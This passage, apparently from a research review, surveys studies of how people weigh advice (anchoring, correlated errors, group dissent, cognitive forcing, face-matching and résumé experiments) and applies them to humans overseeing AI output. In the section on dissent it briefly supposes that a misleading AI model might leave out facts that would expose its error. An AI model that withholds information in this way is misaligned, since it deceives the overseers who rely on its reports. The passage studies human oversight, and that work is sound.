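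People also discount distant opinions when they have several advisers. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, gave students two, four or eight other people's estimates of historical dates. The students tended to disregard the estimates furthest from their own. They still became considerably more accurate, but they would have improved more by dropping those furthest from the group's consensus instead. People who disregard distant opinions lose many of the ones most likely to fall on the other side of the truth from their own.

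### Whether people notice correlated errors

Because a correlation between errors can turn useful advice into harmful advice, a judge would ideally give less weight to advisers whose errors are correlated with each other. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*, tested this in six studies and found that people who saw both kinds of advice in turn generally gave more weight to advisers with dependent errors, even when those advisers were less accurate.

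The main reason was that advisers with dependent errors agree with each other. If three advisers say 140, 142 and 145, a judge who has guessed 100 is outside their whole range and feels outvoted. If they say 90, 140 and 180, her guess looks reasonable, although the second set may contain more information. Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people generally undervalue independent opinions when they conflict. People were partly aware of the problem, though. When Wanzel's participants could choose which kind of advice to get, they preferred advisers with dependent errors only if this did not reduce their own accuracy.

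These experiments concern correlations among advisers. The correlation in the formula, between the judge and a single adviser, is probably even harder to notice, because to the judge it looks like agreement with her own view. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found that advice that agrees with a person's first opinion can worsen overconfidence. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2026) points out that people sometimes create the correlation themselves by telling an adviser their preliminary conclusion when they ask for advice. Someone who includes her own guess in a question to a chatbot takes the same risk.

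### Telling averaging apart from reflection

Averaging helps only if the adviser's estimate carries some information about the truth that the judge's lacks, though it can be less accurate than hers. Reflection, in which advice prompts the judge to deliberate, could in principle help even if the advice were worthless. To show that advice made people think better, researchers have to find a larger gain than averaging alone would have produced.

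That baseline can be high. For Yaniv's first study, the formula predicts that error should fall by about 23 percent, assuming uncorrelated errors and that the students used their average weight on every question. Error actually fell by 20 percent, so reflection isn't obviously needed to explain the gain. The comparison is rough because the students' weights varied a lot, which cancels less error than a constant weight would. They may have made up some of the difference by relying more on advice when their own guess was weak.

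Yaniv's third study comes closer to isolating reflection. It gave students made-up advice that disagreed with their answers but contained no new information, and reconsidering the questions did not significantly improve their accuracy. There was still a trace of something more than averaging, because the students gave an average weight of about 0.34 to advice that pointed toward the truth and 0.28 to advice that pointed away from it. Yaniv suggests that they found more support in memory for the helpful advice.

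Herzog and Hertwig made reflection more useful by asking for it explicitly. Half of their students just estimated every date a second time. The other half had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and then give a new one. The researchers averaged each student's two answers, and also averaged each student's first answer with that of another random student.

| Second estimate | Reduction in error after averaging | How often the two estimates bracketed the truth |
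|---|---|---|
| Same student, estimating again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same student, after looking for mistakes | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Looking for mistakes helped a little more than half as much as getting another person's opinion. The students who did it were also paid for the better of their two answers, which encouraged bolder guesses, so Herzog and Hertwig ran a further group to rule this out as the cause. Most of the benefit came from averaging the old and new answers, because the search for mistakes had produced a somewhat different error. The new answers alone were not reliably more accurate than the old ones. So reflection can itself help by making errors cancel, and a judge who replaces her first answer instead of averaging the two may lose much of the gain.

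Researchers can also study the content of advice separately from the judge's reflection. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) gave some participants other people's calorie estimates under conditions that prevented them from forming their own opinion. The researchers theorized that people would use others' opinions better if they suspended their own judgment. These participants had no opinion to reconsider, so any accuracy they achieved had to come from the estimates they were given.

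A direct test would record everyone's first estimate and then randomly assign people to four groups. One group would reconsider without advice, another would learn only that an adviser disagreed, and a third would see the adviser's number. The last group would not see the number, but a computer would combine it with each person's first estimate, using the average weight it received from the group that saw it. If people who saw the number did better than the computer's combinations, they must have done something more useful than averaging at a fixed weight. They might have thought of new considerations or judged well when to follow the advice. If people who learned only of the disagreement did better than those who reconsidered without advice, learning of it must have helped, since they had no number to average.

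The experimenters could also vary how strongly the advisers' errors correlated with the judges', for instance by drawing some advisers from people who had read the same misleading article as the judges. The benefit of averaging should shrink as the correlation rises, and following the advice should do harm once the correlation exceeds J/A. Any gain from judges thinking again would not necessarily follow that pattern.

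## Advice as an anchor and as a lesson about scale

A number can pull a person's estimate toward it even when she knows it is unrelated to the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, and the number an anchor. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25 percent, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45 percent.

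Reasonably following advice is easy to confuse with anchoring, because both move a person toward a number. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, criticizes a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues for confusing them. Participants in the study predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate and gave them practice cases in which it was. In the real test, the researchers reversed some of the AI's predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58 percent. When participants accepted the wrong predictions, the researchers called it anchoring bias. Collins objects that the participants had good reason to trust the AI and were using the evidence they had.

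To show that anchoring affects how people use advice, researchers therefore have to give them advice that they know is worthless.

### Advice that people know is useless

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which judges were told that advice was useless and still moved toward it. Some may have used the advice on purpose, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for this. The part of the movement that came from anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice. People usually give advice too little weight, but they give useless advice too much, since the right weight for it is zero.

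*Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (Schultze, 2010) reports an earlier version of the test, in which judges did not completely ignore numbers that a computer had supposedly generated at random. Schultze offers two explanations. People partly misjudge how valid the numbers are. They also ask themselves whether a number could be right, which brings to mind knowledge that fits it. Someone who sees 2,500 kilometers for the distance from London to Rome might think of the Alps and the long drive, and then rely too much on those thoughts in her next estimate.

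An older explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence of such one-way adjustment.

Labeling a number as arbitrary reduces its influence. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the anchors less weight, but the anchors still systematically affected their final judgments. Whether the source was a person or a computer made no difference. A warning that an AI assistant is unreliable would probably also weaken the assistant's influence without removing it.

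### How a useless number can help

An anchor can improve accuracy by pulling people away from absurd answers. Suppose two people estimate the distance from London to Rome, which is about 1,400 kilometers. One says 1,600 and the other, who has little idea of distances, says 9,000. Both then see 2,500, a number drawn at random from a plausible range of distances between European cities, and move 20 percent of the way toward it.

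The first person's estimate rises to 1,780, and her error nearly doubles, from 200 to 380 kilometers. The second person's estimate falls to 7,700, and his error shrinks from 7,600 to 6,300. Their average error falls from 3,900 to 3,340, although the number had nothing to do with London or Rome.

The random number doesn't help anyone tell which cities are far apart, but it does indicate the scale of the answer, because it came from a plausible range. If it had been 50,000, it would have made both people's estimates worse. The sense-of-scale explanation for the forecasting experiment is that the bad assistant's advice helped in the same way, so its users gave fewer absurd answers.

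### Learning from advice on earlier questions

If advice teaches people about scale, it should also improve their first estimates on later questions, before they see advice on those questions. Averaging can't explain such an improvement, because people don't yet have a second number to combine with their own. Schultze and colleagues tested this prediction in three experiments published in 2025.

In the first experiment, 189 students estimated the distances between 30 pairs of European capitals. For the first 10 pairs, they all worked alone, making one estimate and then a second after thinking it over. For the other 20, a control group continued in the same way, while two groups saw someone else's estimate before making their second one. One group had the same adviser throughout, and the other had a randomly chosen adviser each time. The advisers were people who had done the task earlier,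 and the students learned nothing about how accurate the advisers were.

The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true distance. (The researchers counted the first estimate for the eleventh pair as practice, because nobody had seen any advice yet.)

| Group | First estimates, practice | First estimates, test | Final estimates, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 65% | 70% | 71% |
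| Same adviser | 60% | 49% | 44% |
| Changing advisers | 66% | 46% | 41% |

During the test, both advised groups made significantly better first estimates than the control group, and did not differ significantly from each other. Their final estimates were off by 43 percent on average, 28 percentage points less than the control group's. But their first estimates were already off by only 47 percent, so 5 of those 28 points came from using the advice on the question it was about. Schultze and colleagues therefore attribute about 83 percent of the benefit to learning and 17 percent to weighting the advice.

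This split applies only to a series of similar questions. Yaniv's students dated all 15 events before they saw any advice, so this kind of learning could not have improved their first estimates. Schultze and colleagues also note that there may be little to learn when judge and adviser already understand the task about equally well. Most or all of the benefit would then come from weighting.

This learning may also explain part of egocentric discounting. A judge who has already brought her estimates into line with her adviser's may see little reason to adjust them further on each question. Her weight of advice would then be low even though the adviser had influenced her a great deal.

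### Good, mediocre and terrible advisers

In the second experiment, 132 students estimated the weight of objects in the room, such as a hammer and an umbrella, without touching them. Some had no adviser. Each of the others got advice from the best, middle or worst performer among 61 people who had done the task earlier, and knew their adviser's rank.

| Adviser | Adviser's own error | Judges' first estimates | Judges' final estimates |
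|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 199% | 201% |
| Best of 61 | 33% | 84% | 62% |
| Middle of 61 | 150% | 120% | 115% |
| Worst of 61 | 523% | 235% | 248% |

Judges with the mediocre adviser made significantly better first estimates than judges with no adviser, and did not do significantly worse than judges with the best adviser. They also did better than their own adviser. Average errors this large come mainly from overestimates, and an adviser who overestimates weights by less than the judge does can still teach the judge to guess lower.

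Judges with the worst adviser did somewhat worse than those without an adviser, but the difference was not statistically significant. They knew that their adviser had come last, but they put the adviser's average error at 134 percent, about a quarter of the true figure. Judges with the middle adviser guessed 44 percent when the true figure was 150 percent. People who know an adviser's rank may still have little idea how large the adviser's errors are.

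The third experiment returned to city distances. Each of 160 students had an adviser who was either the best of 76 people, off by 22 percent, or the worst, off by 146 percent. Half of the students knew their adviser's rank. After some practice alone, students with the good adviser improved, and the error in their first estimates fell from 68 to 32 percent if they knew the rank and from 56 to 37 percent if they didn't. Students with the bad adviser got slightly worse in both cases, from 63 to 66 percent and from 58 to 67 percent, but the change was not significant.

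Knowing the adviser's rank had no significant effect on learning. Students who didn't know it could still tell to some extent which kind of adviser they had. They estimated the good adviser's error at 37 percent and the bad one's at 49, but they again greatly underestimated the bad adviser's errors.

These results don't show that bad advice is harmless. In both experiments, judges who received the worst adviser's advice did slightly worse, and the studies were too small to rule out a moderate harm. Only one adviser represented each level of quality, so that person's habits may also have affected the result. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized terrible advice because it was implausible, as 30,000 kilometers would be for the distance from London to Rome. They warn that bad but plausible advice could do more damage, though it could also help if it erred in the opposite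 direction from the judge.

Advisers who share a judge's bias can't teach her a better sense of scale. For example, people tend to underestimate large quantities, and Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) note in *Crowd control* that showing them randomly chosen estimates from others does not reduce this bias.

### How much of the gain was learning

The 83 percent figure comes from group averages, which a few people with huge errors can distort. In the first experiment, the control group's test errors had an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 81 points. Since errors can't fall below zero, a few people must have been very far off. The worst judge the researchers kept had an average error of 458 percent during practice. One such person in a control group of 62 would raise its average by about 6 points, more than the 5-point gain from weighting.

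The benefit looks smaller when measured by how many people improved. Among the advised students, 64 percent made better first estimates in the test than in practice, but so did 55 percent of the control group, even though that group's average got worse. With groups of this size, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The students who had done worst in practice gained the most. Their practice error strongly predicted their later gain (standardized coefficient 0.89), while the quality of the advice they received did not. Part of this relationship would appear even without advice, because the gain is the practice error minus the test error, and people who do unusually badly at first tend to do better later. But that can't explain the whole result, because the control group had equally large practice errors and did not improve on average. The advised groups' errors also became much less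 spread out, while the control group's became more spread out. So advice probably did help the worst judges, mainly by teaching them roughly how large the answers should be.

A different baseline hardly changes the split. Measured against the final estimates they made in practice, the advised students improved by about 21 points, and weighting contributed 5 of those, just under a quarter. But this baseline also includes some very bad judges. The gain from weighting was smaller but more consistent from person to person, so it may account for a larger share of what an ordinary judge gained. Comparing medians in the public data would help settle this.

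The third experiment gives better evidence that ordinary judges can learn too. With the good adviser, 84 percent of students improved, compared with 55 percent with the bad one. A few extreme judges couldn't produce a difference that large. The difference also counts against the idea that people improve simply because having an adviser keeps them more engaged, since both groups had one. The researchers estimate that learning accounted for about three-quarters of the good adviser's benefit.

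Schultze and colleagues also separated errors of scale from errors of order. A student who doubles every distance has the scale wrong but may still know which cities are farthest apart. In all three experiments, advice mostly reduced errors of scale and left errors of order about the same.

It's less clear whether the students gained lasting knowledge or anchored on numbers they had just seen. A student who has read that one pair of cities is 1,500 kilometers apart may start from that number on the next question. Schultze and colleagues expect the improvement to last, because similar gains from group discussion do, but they didn't test this. Retesting the students a week later would show whether it lasts.

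### How distance changes the pull of advice

Advice can influence a judge more or less depending on how far it is from her first estimate. Earlier studies found that people give distant advice less weight, but most sorted advice into a few broad categories. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) varied the distance in small steps. In the first experiment, 27 students estimated 60 distances between cities, with advice supposedly from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100. A computer actually generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's estimate by 5 to 75 percent.

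The weight of advice was low for advice very close to the student's estimate, rose steeply with distance and then slowly declined. Students ignored the closest advice about 80 percent of the time, probably because they saw it as practically the same as their own answer, but it still made them more confident. This effect faded with distance and disappeared when the advice was about 35 to 40 percent away. The added confidence had no basis, since the computer had made the advice from the students' own estimates.

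Distant advice can move people's estimates further even when they give it less weight. A judge who gives a weight of 0.4 to advice 20 percent above her estimate raises her estimate by 8 percent. If she gives a weight of only 0.3 to advice 150 percent above it, she raises her estimate by 45 percent. In a later experiment with distances of up to 150 percent, students' estimates kept moving further as the advice became more distant, at a roughly constant rate. The same happened even when the adviser had supposedly ranked 78th out of 100, though students with that adviser ignored the advice nearly twice as often.

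So even with discounting, very wrong advice does more damage than slightly wrong advice, at least over this range. The results also contradict social judgment theory, an older theory of persuasion, which predicts that people move most toward moderately different opinions and less toward extreme ones.

Experts respond to distance in much the same way. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) asked 157 British family doctors to estimate how likely patients in written cases were to have bowel cancer. The doctors then saw a validated algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Their average weight of advice was 0.54, well above the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across many studies. They kept their own estimate 29 percent of the time and fully adopted the algorithm's estimate 27 percent of the time.

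The further the algorithm's estimate was from the doctors', the more they changed their own estimates, although the increase slowed slightly as the gap widened. In an earlier interview study, experienced doctors had said they ignored such algorithms when they disagreed with them.

### From numbers to verdicts

Overseers often have to give a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a proof is correct. The benefits of anchoring and learned scale apply only partly to these verdicts, because there are no absurdly large or small values to rule out.

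Advice can still change the estimates behind a decision, but this matters only if they cross the threshold where the overseer would decide differently. The same family doctors also said how likely they were to refer each patient urgently to a specialist. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, found that seeing the algorithm's estimate changed the doctors' inclination to refer 26 percent of the time but completely switched their decision only 3 percent. A doctor who refers every patient with a risk above 5 percent will refer a patient whether she thinks the risk is 30 percent or 12 percent.

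A sense of scale learned from advice would matter more to overseers who give scores. Suppose a reviewer grades answers from 1 to 10 with an AI assistant whose grades are consistently two points too high. She might gradually become more generous too, even on answers the assistant never graded. If many reviewers used the same assistant, they would all make this error, and averaging their scores would not remove it. An accurate assistant could help in the same way, by showing a new reviewer how strict to be. The experiments with distances and weights make both effects plausible but do not test them.

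Learning the right scale would help an overseer less when she has to choose the better of two answers. That depends on ranking them correctly, and advice barely improved the students' ability to rank.

Learning also complicates a common safeguard, having the overseer record her own judgment before she sees the AI's. The AI's answer on the current case can't influence that first judgment, but what she learned from its answers on earlier cases can. After 20 similar cases, her first judgment may already follow the AI's scale, so her agreement with the AI would be weaker evidence than it looks. To measure this effect, the people running the review could compare her first judgments with those of a reviewer who has never used the AI.

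## Disagreement and delay as prompts to think

Advice could also help a judge by making her think again. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued since the 1980s that people who disagree with a group can improve its thinking even when they are wrong.

Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues explain in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* that people think more about an issue whenever others disagree with them, but how they think depends on who disagrees. When a majority disagrees, people look at the question from the majority's point of view, search for information that supports it and tend to end up agreeing. Disagreement from a minority leads them to consider the question from several sides, and they may notice answers they would otherwise have missed, though they don't necessarily examine the minority's own arguments very closely. On this view, dissenters are useful even when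 they are wrong, because they prompt others to think.

In their own experiment, 52 groups of five women in Berkeley spent 20 minutes thinking of ways to reduce traffic congestion. Groups told to debate and criticize each other's ideas came up with significantly more ideas than groups given no special instructions, but not significantly more than groups told to avoid criticism. The researchers counted the ideas but didn't test whether any would reduce traffic. Researchers need a question with a right answer to find out whether a wrong opinion makes a judgment more accurate.

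### Groups choosing a pilot

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. In most groups, each member read only six of the ten facts about each candidate. The researchers divided the facts so that the best candidate looked like the worst.

| | Best candidate | Each of the other three |
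|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |
| The six facts each member read | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The group has the facts it needs, but no member can identify the right answer from her own share. In trials beforehand, 87 percent of people who read all the facts chose the best candidate, compared with 11 percent of those who read only one member's share.

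The students studied their facts, privately named their favorite candidate and handed back the sheets. The researchers then formed some groups whose members agreed on a favorite and others whose members disagreed. They told every group that its members knew different things and that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Members' favorites before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
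|---|---|
| All favored the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The other 19 groups, in which everyone had read all the facts, all chose correctly.

Twelve of the groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong settled on a candidate whom none of their members had favored, which supports Nemeth's claim. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with two others or all three disagreed with each other. But the evidence is thin, because if one more unanimous group had found the best candidate, the difference between 7 and 26 percent would no longer have been statistically significant (p would have risen from 0.04 to 0.11).

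Having one member who favored the best candidate made a larger difference, with stronger statistical support. That comparison is harder to interpret, though, because the researchers couldn't assign students to favor that candidate. Students who did so after reading a misleading selection of facts may have differed from the others in some way.

Videotapes of the discussions suggest that disagreement helped by leading groups to talk more about the best candidate. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous groups. They also mentioned more of the facts (71 percent, compared with 54 percent) and repeated them about twice as often. One unanimous group made its choice without mentioning any facts. In the longer discussions, facts about the best candidate came up even if nobody favored that candidate. Once the researchers accounted for how much a group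 had discussed the best candidate, disagreement made no further difference.

Longer discussion alone is probably not enough to improve decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point to other experiments in which groups discussed more without deciding better. In their own experiment, the groups that disagreed also had less one-sided discussions, in which they spent less of their time repeating facts that everyone already knew or that supported the speaker's preferred option.

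Disagreement could lead to the right answer because the group's members together already had every fact they needed. Each member, however wrong about the candidates, knew two strengths of the best one that the others had not read about. But an overseer who lacks the expertise to judge a proof won't gain it by disagreeing with an AI, even if the disagreement may make her think longer.

The members who were wrong were also honest and wanted the group to succeed, since a correct choice gave them a chance to win a voucher. A misleading assistant might leave out the facts that would expose its error. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also warn that reading a different opinion alone may not have the same effect as discussing it in a group.

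### Real and role-played dissent

The psychologists Stasser and Titus, who introduced this kind of experiment in 1985, had already tested whether disagreement helps and found no benefit. In some groups of four, they gave two members facts that favored one wrong candidate and the other two facts that favored another wrong candidate. Of these groups, 12 percent chose the best candidate, compared with 24 percent of groups in which everyone's facts favored the same wrong candidate.

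The likely reason is that the facts often did not produce the intended disagreement. At most 15 of 57 groups had the pattern of opinions that Stasser and Titus wanted, according to a later calculation. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this by forming groups after learning what each student thought. They add that a two-against-two split may also affect a discussion differently from a lone dissenter.

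Lone dissenters also helped little in an experiment that some of the same researchers published in 2002. Groups with one dissenter found the best candidate 5 percent of the time, and unanimous groups never did. Groups whose members all disagreed succeeded 50 percent of the time, but there were only three candidates, so one member of each of these groups was always right. The evidence that wrong dissent helps therefore comes largely from the 12 successful groups in the 2006 study.

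Groups can't always find someone who really disagrees, so they sometimes ask a member to play devil's advocate and argue against whatever the others favor. Reviews of this technique found that it improves group decisions. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the improvement may come from the more orderly discussion the technique imposes.

Role-played dissent seems to work less well than sincere dissent. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that a sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions to a problem than a person assigned to the role did. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that devil's advocates were less effective than real disagreement at stopping groups from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice. People may find it easy to dismiss arguments they know the speaker doesn't believe.

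An AI instructed to disagree is playing a role too. In 2024, Chiang, Lu and colleagues had a language model argue against another AI's recommendations while groups of people discussed them. They saw some sign that the groups relied on the recommendations more appropriately. A related method shows an overseer arguments for both answers.

### Considering the opposite and guessing twice

A person can also disagree with herself. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Participants who were asked to be fair still became more extreme in their views, but those who were asked to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite did not.

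The same technique, called considering the opposite, weakens anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after suggesting a price that was too high or too low. The suggested price influenced experts less if they first had to say what was wrong with it. An overseer could similarly list reasons an AI's answer might be wrong before she accepts it.

A simple way to improve an estimate is to make a second one and average the two. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people the same factual questions twice and averaged each person's answers. If the second guess came immediately, averaging helped about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess. If it came three weeks later, averaging helped about a third as much, presumably because people had partly forgotten their first answer and so made a different error.

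The students in Herzog and Hertwig's study did better than this without the long wait, by looking for mistakes in their first answer, but most of their gain also came from averaging their two answers. Yes-or-no verdicts can't be averaged, so looking again helps an overseer only if she can tell which of her two answers is better.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing, an idea from research on medical errors, interrupts people's routine at the moment of decision to make them think. Examples include a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Users often accepted an AI's wrong suggestions even when they were given explanations, which many designers had hoped would help them notice mistakes. The researchers suspected that people seldom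 study each explanation and mostly rely on a general impression of the AI's competence.

In one study, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for something similar in flavor. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few.

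Some participants worked without AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of how confident the AI was. The researchers also tested three forcing designs:

- Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while the screen told them that the AI was processing the image.

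| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the suggestion immediately, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the AI alone would have scored 75 percent. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to make people click, answer first or wait.

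Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but, on average, did not like or trust them significantly less. However, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface based on users' preferences could therefore choose one that made users less careful.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort, and split them into a high and a low half. They concluded that forcing mainly helped the high half, which was already better at the task. This is true of the full answer, which also required the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the high half got the full answer right 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without it. The low half's improvement, from 3 to 6 percent, was not significant.

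Both halves, though, improved significantly and by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8 to 29 percent in the high half and from 9 to 26 percent in the low half. So people who don't enjoy mental effort also became better at noticing that something was wrong, but may have had more trouble working out what to do instead. People who enjoy mental effort liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the plain ones, while the other half showed no significant difference.

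### Delayed advice in face matching

*To Trust or to Think* tested a simulated AI on a low-stakes task, years before most people had used a chatbot. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two similar delays with a real face recognition model. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border guard does with a passport. The model was right 92.5 percent of the time.

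In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for only 27 percent of those pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When they had to ask for the verdict, they did slightly worse if the AI was right and slightly better if it was wrong, though the latter difference was not significant.

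Showing the AI's verdict only on request protected people from its mistakes mainly when they didn't ask for it. Those who asked were especially likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. They probably asked because they were unsure, which also made them less able to notice a mistake.

In the second experiment, people always saw the AI's verdict but had to ask for its similarity score for the two faces. When they asked, they followed the verdict less often, so they seem to have asked mostly when they doubted it. Following the verdict less often made them less accurate when it was right.

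In the last experiment, 86 people first decided on their own and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from their own. They could then change their answer. The table gives the number of wrong final answers per 1,000 pairs.

| Wrong final answers | Verdict shown immediately | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 56 | 40 |
| When the AI was wrong | 21 | 28 |
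| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference in the totals was not significant, but the differences in the other two rows were. Deciding first left people with more of the AI's errors, although it is supposed to protect against them. In 19 of the 28 cases, the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI. Since there was no disagreement, she saw no advice and had no reason to look again.

When people did see that the AI disagreed, they used this information fairly well. They gave up a wrong answer 59 percent of the time when the AI was right, and a right answer only 16 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. With this design they were right 93.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. An overseer who double-checks her work only when an AI disagrees could gain in the same way, but she would miss the errors she shares with the AI.

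### Questions about an AI's plan

AI assistants now often write a plan before carrying out a task, so that the user can check whether the assistant has understood the request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan make people more critical. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written for five writing tasks. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans, such as a missing step in a plan for reorganizing city council minutes.

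One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted error.

The paper's summary says the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered it did miss significantly fewer errors than people who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, so the what-if question may just have made people slightly worse at catching errors. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful.

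A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, suggested that people who answered the question about assumptions gave less accurate feedback than people who answered no questions. But it also reversed the order of all four groups and made the tasks with errors look easier than the tasks without them, although participants had found them harder. The researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in this analysis. If so, it supports asking the question about assumptions.

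Even then, the question may have not only made people think but also drawn their attention to the planted errors, because GPT-4o had written a specific set of possible assumptions for each step. The what-if question used a standard template without such hints.

Researchers have also tried partial explanations, including in work from 2025, leaving out part of the AI's reasoning so that users have to work it out themselves. Ghosh and colleagues report that in earlier studies, partial explanations and explanations of why an AI chose one option over another reduced overreliance, in some cases without making people less accurate on the task. Their summary deserves some caution because they say Buçinca's experiment asked people why the AI might be wrong, which none of its three forcing designs did.

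### The cost of resisting wrong advice

People who become better at resisting wrong advice usually also reject right advice more often. Kokje and colleagues conclude this about delayed advice, although they found the opposite in their last experiment.

Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point in Buçinca's experiment because people with a forcing design must have done worse when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and on those, forcing raised the share of right ingredients by 19 percentage points. The averages imply that on the other three quarters, people with a forcing design found the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

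Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. If forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, it has no net effect when the AI is right about 79 percent of the time. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, forcing lowers overall accuracy by almost 4 points. These estimates are rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and people might react differently to a better AI. But they suggest that forcing people to think about every answer makes less sense as AI systems improve, at least if all errors are equally bad.

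Wrongly rejecting good advice is often less harmful than wrongly accepting bad advice. Someone who checks code for security holes may gladly reject several safe changes to catch one dangerous one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, for instance when the AI is uncertain. This would limit the drawbacks of forcing, but it would not help against errors that the AI makes with confidence.

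### Whether a weaker AI keeps people attentive

Another way to make people think might be to give them an AI they know is mediocre. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge only the candidates' mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he could check whether the recruiters were right.

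He randomly gave each recruiter a nearly perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them what they were getting. According to *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, the three AIs were right about 99, 85 and 75 percent of the time.

Dell'Acqua had predicted from a simple mathematical model that a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Suppose that a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter and that checking a candidate carefully takes effort worth 0.1. She will check only if the AI leaves her less than 90 percent sure. If the AI makes her 95 percent sure, she skips the check and is wrong one time in 20. A useless AI never makes her that sure, so she checks every candidate and, in the model, always gets it right. She is also always right with a perfect AI. An AI between these extremes can lead her to skip checks and make mistakes,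 so making a poor AI somewhat better can reduce her accuracy.

The model assumes that a careful check always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that without this assumption, accuracy would still fall at first as the AI improved, but would end up higher with a perfect AI than with a useless one.

In the experiment, recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each résumé than recruiters with the good one, and were less likely to simply accept its recommendation. They also got better at working with it over time, and their judgments were more accurate. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but their readiness to overrule an AI hurt their performance when the AI was perfect.

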